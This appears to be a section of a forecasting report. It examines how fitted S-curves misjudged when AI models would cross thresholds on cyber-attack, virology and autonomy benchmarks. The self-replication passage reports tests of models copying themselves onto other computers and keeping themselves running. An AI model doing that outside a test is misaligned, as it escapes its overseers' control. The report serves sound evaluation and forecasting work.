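Forecasters who could use more than a fitted curve also underestimated Cybench scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 62%, but the actual best score was 82%. In logits, the rise from the starting score of 35% was almost twice as large as the median forecast implied.

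The forecasters still did better than the refit available after o3-mini, which gave 50% for the same date, down from 89% in the first fit. Based on the few dozen explanations that respondents left, Epoch AI suggests that forecasts were low because some people relied on the suite's reputation for difficulty instead of extrapolating its trend, while others expected developers to avoid publishing high cyber scores that would invite scrutiny. A curve fitted to past scores cannot account for such disclosure decisions.

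Forecasters in the survey made the opposite mistake on SWE-bench Verified and guessed too high, with a median forecast of 88% against an outcome of 80.9%. Some had argued that scores rise quickly on the steep part of an S-curve. That argument would have worked well for Cybench in 2025 but not here, so it is a poor guide unless the forecaster also knows how fast the suite will climb and how many of its tasks are solvable.

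The forecasting site Metaculus asked the same question in *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* (2024). An early median was 70.3%, with the middle half of the distribution between 59.3% and 80%. That was closer to the outcome than the survey median, but it was based on only eight forecasters. The estimate later rose to 82.6%, almost exactly the final score, probably because Anthropic had published Opus 4.5's result by then.

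Metaculus also asked directly when a model would score 80%, but for models of a particular size. One question, about models on the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had one forecaster. Similar questions covered models on the scale of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. These questions are about how soon a capability will become cheap, which matters for misuse, but the date will be later than for the best model of any size.

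Pimpale and colleagues' high-elicitation forecast of 66% for January 2026 was also too low, because Opus 4.5 had scored 82% two months earlier.

### From half a network to all of it

Cybench tasks test separate skills. To see whether models can combine them, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. A model's average number of completed steps, divided by 32, is a second bounded score.

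Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. For comparison, a logistic curve with a growth rate of 1.5 a year takes eleven months to rise from 50% to 80%.

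However, an average of 16 steps is a different measure from a complete attack. If 6 of 10 attempts reach step 32, the average is at least 19.2 steps, or 60%, which may still be below an 80% threshold. For someone worried about an autonomous attack, the first complete run is probably the event that matters, and it can happen while the average is well below the ceiling.

A simple model shows why complete runs can become common so quickly. Suppose a model succeeds at each step with the same probability p and one failure ends the attempt. It then completes

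p(1 - p^32) / (1 - p)

steps on average and finishes with probability p^32. An average of 16 steps corresponds to a p of 95.3%, and finishing six times in ten corresponds to 98.4%. Cutting the failure rate per step from 4.7% to 1.6% therefore raises the chance of finishing from about one in five to three in five. The steps of a real attack differ in difficulty, so one hard step can hold a model back for longer than this and then give way all at once.

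AISI's second simulated network gave even less warning. No model had completed it until the newer version of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The logit of zero is undefined, so no line can be fitted to a series of zeros, and a forecaster tracking complete runs would have had no crossing date until the first success. No model could solve AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

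AISI got a large improvement from a later checkpoint (a saved stage of training) of a model it had already tested. A forecaster who plots one score per release date would have to decide whether to replace the old score or add a second one. AISI also found that scores depend on how much text the model may process. It allowed up to 100 million tokens (pieces of words) per attempt and expects a larger budget would raise scores further.

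### Growth trends that newer models overtook

Cyber forecasters can avoid choosing a ceiling by tracking time horizons, as METR does for software tasks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks, at 80% reliability, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

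The change in doubling time greatly shifts the crossing date for a distant threshold. AISI put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there takes 4.9 doublings. At eight months per doubling, the crossing falls in January 2029, and at 4.7 months, around the end of August 2027. By spring 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or longer on every attempt. That result makes both dates look much too late, although six tasks are too few to measure an eight-hour horizon well.

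The next two models did not follow the trend estimated in February. That estimate had seemed robust because leaving out any single model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But this check only tests whether one model dominates the existing data, and can't show whether the next model will follow the trend. AISI describes the exponential as an imperfect model, not a prediction, and does not know whether the two models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

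The suite may not settle the question. Its longest task takes 12 hours, and human experts have timed only a little over a third of the tasks. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The horizon has no upper limit in principle, but it is calculated from pass rates, which cannot exceed 100%, and the newest models are already close to that.

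Pooling many suites gives a steadier measure. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, which had risen roughly in a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). If later models keep Mythos Preview's lead, crossing dates predicted from the old trend will be about seven months too late. If the index instead returns to the old line, the error will shrink.

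Seven months is less than the error of three of the four Cybench refits made before the crossing, but the comparison favours the index because Epoch AI drew its trend after most of the models had appeared, while each refit used only the scores available at the time. The index also mainly measures the ability to exploit known weaknesses. Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering new weaknesses less clear, because companies greatly increased their spending on finding them when Mythos Preview appeared.

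Epoch AI directly used effective ceilings. It set the maximum at 95% for one suite, where about 5% of the task descriptions were too vague, and at 65% for another, whose designers estimated that only 60 to 70% of the tasks were solvable. On the second suite, a raw score of 52% therefore counts as 80%. The index barely changed with any ceiling from 50% upwards, which is reassuring for a pooled trend but doesn't help forecast when the raw score on that suite will reach 80%.

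CyScenarioBench, one of the newer suites in the index, was still about where Cybench had been a year or so earlier. Its score is the share of complete attacks a model finishes. Mythos Preview scored 29.2% in April 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 36.7% in June. A logit line through those two scores has a growth rate of 2.0 a year and crosses 80% around June 2027. Between successive Cybench records since mid-2024, the growth rate ranged from 0.5 to 8.6 a year. At those rates, CyScenarioBench scores would go from their June 2026 level to 80% anywhere from late August 2026 to spring 2030.

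## How fitted crossing dates moved on biology and autonomy suites

Most of the Cybench refits put the 80% crossing too late. On the main public virology suite, the fits put the crossing too early, and the date moved later with each of four refits, from March 2026 to February 2028. Most autonomy suites have too few comparable scores for a refit.

### Experts' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test

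The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong or need a next step, and 221 of them include an image. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, built it from questions that 68 virologists contributed and removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that expert virologists averaged only 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities. In the multiple-choice format, a model must select every correct answer, so guessing earns very little and the fit needs no floor.

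Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the experts in April 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro later beat all of them, and GPT-5.5 did the same shortly afterwards, a year after o3. The test did not exist in February 2024, so nobody could have forecast the first crossing from VCT scores, and SecureBio discovered it more than a year after it happened.

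### The crossing date after each new virology record

The scores below for GPT-4o, o1 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, which rounds them to whole percentages. The other scores are SecureBio's. Time is measured in years from GPT-4o's release, and GPT-5.5 is dated to when SecureBio finished testing a pre-release version.

| Model | Date | Time (years) | Score | Logit, ceiling 100% | Logit, ceiling 90% |
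|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 0 | 19% | -1.45 | -1.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 22 Oct 2024 | 0.444 | 33.6% | -0.68 | -0.52 |
| o1 | 5 Dec 2024 | 0.564 | 35% | -0.62 | -0.45 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 0.925 | 43.8% | -0.25 | -0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 1.533 | 48% | -0.08 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 Apr 2026 | 1.906 | 52% | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 Jun 2026 | 2.119 | about 54% | 0.16 | 0.41 |

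The effective ceiling is uncertain because the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio found a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the key. A ceiling of 90% would mean that about 32 answers are wrong or unattainable, which is probably too many, so 90% serves here as a cautious lower value. The experts' average of 22.1% is little help in choosing a ceiling, since experts might miss a question because its answer is disputed or because it is hard.

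The next table gives new calculations from these scores, not forecasts published at the time. As with Cybench, each fit is a straight line through the logits.

| Latest model in the fit | Growth rate (per year) | 50% crossing, ceiling 100% | 80% crossing, ceiling 100% | 80% crossing, ceiling 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1.54 | April 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
| o3 | 1.30 | June 2025 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
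| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.86 | October 2025 | May 2027 | October 2027 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.72 | already passed | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | already passed | February 2028 | August 2028 |

The 50% crossing is a fair test of fitting before the midpoint because every score up to Opus 4.5 was below 50%. GPT-5.5 reached 52% in April 2026, so the fits made after o1 and o3 put the crossing twelve and ten months too early, respectively. If Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 50% in February, each error shrinks by about two months. The fit made after Opus 4.5 put the crossing in the previous month, although the best score was still 48%. The first two fitted dates for the 80% crossing have also passed, but SecureBio's best score is about 54%.

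Lowering the ceiling to 90% delays the 80% crossing by three to six months. The slowdown in growth has a far larger effect. The logit rose by 1.3 a year from GPT-4o to o3 and by only 0.34 a year after that. A line through all seven scores averages the two rates. If growth continues at the recent rate, scores reach 80% in January 2030, almost two years later than in the latest refit.

GPT-4o's score strongly affects the fit because it lies at one end of the line, but it may never have been a record and so may not belong in the series. GPT-4o scored 19%, below the experts' average, three months after Gemini 1.5 Pro had beaten the median expert. Without GPT-4o's score, the crossing moves from February to November 2028.

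SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score a margin of 0.3 points, which can only reflect variation between repeated runs on the same questions. The sampling error on 322 questions is 2.8 points near a score of 50%. The narrow margin is right for comparing two models on this suite, but not for estimating how well either would do on virology questions in general.

The fit does worse when the ceiling is a free parameter. Least squares on the raw scores up to Opus 4.5 gives a ceiling just under 50%, which the next model in the table exceeded. With all seven scores, the fitted ceiling is about 53%, a percentage point below the latest score. Modis found the same bias toward low ceilings in his own fits. Here it would have led a forecaster to conclude that models had stopped improving.

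### Text-only questions and refusals

Some higher published scores come from different tests under the same name. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports 60% for Grok 4 and 61% for Grok 4.1 on the VCT, above Opus 4.5's 48%. But xAI used only the text questions, which make up less than a third of the suite. A forecaster in November 2025 who overlooked this and used Grok 4.1's score as the latest record instead of Opus 4.5's would have put the 80% crossing at August 2026 instead of May 2027.

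Developers' own tests add to the difficulty. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives a VCT score of 57.4%, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives 67.4% for a model released in August. Replacing SecureBio's last two scores with these brings the crossing forward from February 2028 to June 2027. However, xAI's description of the Grok 4.6 test does not specify whether it included the questions with images. If xAI again used only the text questions, the scores in its two cards, 61% and 67.4%, form a separate series. A line through them has a growth rate of 0.38 a year and reaches 80% in May 2028.

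Forecasters should prefer scores that one evaluator obtained in the same way. Justen (2025) did this for 27 models in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, running each benchmark ten times. The top score on the text-only questions rose more than fourfold between November 2022 and April 2025. SecureBio now publishes a dashboard of its own scores, covering more than three years and nine companies, with identical settings for each evaluation.

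Refusals can lower the maximum possible score for some models but not others. On a related SecureBio test about especially dangerous pathogens, GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 refused over 90%. If evaluators count refusals as wrong answers, GPT-5.4 could score at most 65% and Claude Opus 4 less than 10%. SecureBio therefore also scores models on only the questions they answer. This removes the lowered ceiling, but the answered questions may be easier or harder than the refused ones. GPT-5.5 refused none of the VCT questions, so its score in the series needs no correction for refusals.

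The choice of suite can matter more than any of these adjustments. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 scored 87% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge and 34% on a test of reading scientific figures. Mythos Preview scored 81% and 94% on two long-form virology tasks where Anthropic's benchmark was 80%, but 57.4% on the VCT. A forecast that AI will reach "80% in biology" is therefore ambiguous unless the forecaster names the suite.

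### A fivefold threshold with a fourfold maximum

An uplift trial compares people who have an AI model's help with a control group who do not. Anthropic ran one for Claude Opus 4 on planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and set its threshold for serious risk at a fivefold improvement. *AI and Biological Risk*, a 2025 forecasting post, points out that this threshold was impossible to reach, because the control group scored 25% and five times that is 125%.

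The post concludes that the scale must extend above 100%. Otherwise, the fivefold threshold is impossible to reach, because with a control score of 25%, even a perfect score is only a fourfold improvement. The control group would have to score 20% or less. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve to the ratio would need to know whether the scale stops at 100%, since that would rule out a crossing date.

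The measured improvement was 2.53-fold, which corresponds to a score of about 63%. If 100% is the maximum, the improvement can also be expressed in odds, the ratio of success to failure. A score of 25% means odds of one to three, and 63% means odds of about 1.7 to one, a 5.2-fold increase. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, which have no upper limit. The same result is therefore about halfway to the threshold when measured by score and just above it when measured by odds. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant its threshold to apply to odds, but the example shows why a threshold needs to specify its unit.

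Higher-scoring control groups would make the ratio even harder to interpret. If people without the model scored 40%, because they had more skill or better search tools, the maximum ratio would fall to 2.5-fold. A model could then have the same effect on its users' scores but appear less dangerous.

Later trials have not produced a smooth series either. Anthropic counted the critical failures in virology protocols that participants wrote with a model's help. The average was 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Because the average rose before it fell, these three scores cannot be used to predict when failures will approach zero.

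### Test scores and success in the laboratory

Experts have linked VCT performance to a level of risk, though not through a percentage score. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biologists and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe, meaning more than 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. According to *AI and Biological Risk*, the biologists' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of experts on the VCT. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.38% to 0.7%.

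The post argues that o3 had probably met this condition, because it beat 94% of individual experts. Beating individuals is a weaker result than matching a top team, so the argument is plausible but not conclusive. If it is right, the crossing that experts associated with a fivefold rise in risk came in April 2025, at a score of 44%, and 80% was the wrong threshold for forecasters to watch.

Even a clear crossing on the VCT may not mean that a novice with access to AI can do the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of this in 2026 that used models from mid-2025, by which time o3 had scored twice the experts' average on the VCT. In the trial, 5.2% of novices with access to the models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

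The trial does not rule out a modest benefit, because completion rates this low are hard to compare. A trial would need about 1,000 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 10%. The 10% figure matters because the survey's highest risk estimates were for a scenario in which AI enabled 10% of non-experts to complete a demanding virology task and also had two other abilities. In that scenario, the median risk estimate rose to 2.3% a year among biologists and 3% among superforecasters. Trials large enough to detect such a change will be expensive and rare, so laboratory results are unlikely to provide a series that can be fitted with a curve.

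This gap between tests and outcomes also affects where developers and regulators can set thresholds. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical threshold for biological risk from expected harm, as they had for cyber risk, but found the evidence too limited. Grok 4.6 scored three times the experts' average on VCT, and xAI judged that the model remained below the company's safety thresholds for hazardous knowledge.

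### RE-Bench and its assumed maximum

Autonomy suites often lack the fixed ceiling that makes a VCT fit possible. RE-Bench has no such ceiling, and the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, used a logistic fit to its scores with an assumed upper bound. Pimpale and colleagues chose their own bound of 1.67 and projected that scores would reach the expert baseline of 1 in December 2026.

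How much that choice matters depends on the threshold. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast implies a curve that reaches 0.46 in January 2025 and 0.73 in January 2026. Each row of the next table uses a logistic curve that passes through those two values but has a different maximum.

| Assumed maximum | Date for a score of 1 | Date for a score of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | April 2027 | never |
| 1.5 | January 2027 | never |
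| 1.67 | December 2026 | June 2029 |
| 2 | November 2026 | July 2028 |
| 3 | October 2026 | January 2028 |

The crossing dates for the expert baseline fall within about three months of each other for any maximum between 1.5 and 3. The date for a score of 1.5 varies much more. Raising the maximum from 1.67 to 2 makes the crossing eleven months earlier, and raising it to 3 makes it another six or seven months earlier. With a maximum of 1.5 or less, the curve never reaches that score. To choose between these curves, a forecaster needs evidence of how much better than the experts a perfect solution would be.

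### Self-replication and planning scores

AISI tests whether models could copy themselves onto other computers and keep running. The success rate on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. If the two scores were exactly 5% and 60%, a logit line through them would have a growth rate of 1.7 a year and reach 80% seven months after the second score.

A first score of "under 5%" covers a wide range in logits. If it was 1%, the growth rate is 2.5 a year and the remaining wait is under five months. If it was 5% and the ceiling is 90%, the wait is more than nine months. These dates are closer together than those for the VCT because the latest score is already above the midpoint. A forecaster with only the first score could not have estimated a growth rate.

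Public trackers do not fill the gap. In spring 2026, TakeOverBench still listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the record-holder on RepliBench, a self-replication suite, with a score of 68%. The entry was 13 months old, and models had since improved so much on other suites that the actual record was probably higher.

TakeOverBench also lists METR's time horizon as a percentage, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 12%. That model's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes is 12% of 40 hours, so 100% appears to represent one working week, which horizons can exceed. Counting from Opus 4.5's release, horizons would reach 40 hours in August 2027 at METR's seven-month doubling time, or around the end of 2026 if they doubled every 4.3 months. METR's current tasks are too short to confirm either crossing.

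A forecast for a nearer threshold was more accurate. *AI and Biological Risk* started from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, assumed a doubling every four months, and forecast an eight-hour horizon around April 2026. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, so the forecast was only two months late. It covered fewer than two doublings, so an error in the growth rate had little time to build up. The post also used the forecast date to estimate when AI could help experts with new biological research, but acknowledged that software horizons are at best a very weak proxy for that.

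### A forecast that changed when one model was added

Pooling scores from many suites can make up for a short series, but it introduces its own instability. In February 2026, one analyst used other benchmarks to predict the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex before METR had reported them. The analyst added four suites to Epoch AI's pooled capability index and refitted it on ten suites, then used a regression across eight models that METR had already measured to convert capability into a time horizon.

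The first fit put Opus 4.6 far ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex. The analyst's followers on social media had expected Codex to lead, with average guesses of 7.9 hours for Opus and 8.7 hours for Codex. On the only suite with scores for both models, Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%. Opus led the fit mainly because it scored very high on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that the index rated as the most difficult suite.

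Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, with results on many of the same suites. Its strong score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles lowered the index's estimate of their difficulty, while the estimate for SWE-Bench Pro rose. After the refit, Codex came out slightly ahead of Opus, and Gemini led with 11 hours. Codex and Opus had no new scores, but their estimates changed because Gemini's results altered the estimated difficulty of the suites used to compare them.

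The analyst had distrusted the first result because they suspected that the companies had published their most flattering scores, and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus. METR later estimated about 12 hours. That error is large in hours, but it equals only two months of progress when horizons double every 4.3 months. A pooled estimate can therefore rank two similar models wrongly and still be useful for dating a threshold. It is least reliable when new models have few scores in common, as these two did.

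### Cyber, biology and autonomy compared

Cybench and the VCT are the only suites here with enough records for a sequence of refits. On both, the fitted 80% date moved by more than a year, mostly because the fitted growth rate changed.

| | Cybench | VCT |
|---|---|---|
| Range of fitted 80% dates, ceiling 100% | September 2025 to March 2027 | March 2026 to February 2028 |
| Largest change from one new model | 18 months later | 11 months later |
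| Direction | later once, then steadily earlier | later every time |
| Delay from a 90% ceiling | 1 to 5 months | 3 to 6 months |
| Outcome | 80% in November 2025 | not reached in SecureBio's tests |

A general correction is risky because the errors on Cybench and the VCT ran in opposite directions. After Cybench, a forecaster might reasonably have moved every fitted crossing date at least nine months earlier. That would have worsened the VCT forecasts, which were already too early.

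Differences in training may explain part of the contrast. A program can check whether a model has found the hidden text in a hacking task, which makes such tasks convenient for reinforcement learning. VCT answers depend on experts' agreement, and many require interpreting an image. Developers also have reasons to improve cyber skills for defenders, but may hold back training on hazardous biology. The scores can't separate these causes, and a change in any of them could alter the growth rate again.

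For autonomy, the time horizon is the closest equivalent to a sequence of refits. Progress on it since 2024 has outpaced the long-run trend and moved crossing dates earlier. Self-replication has two imprecise scores, and fitting an S-curve to RE-Bench requires a maximum that nobody has measured. The uplift trials have changed both their measure and their participants. For these three, a forecaster can calculate what a given assumption implies, but there is not yet a record of refits to show how far the date is likely to move.
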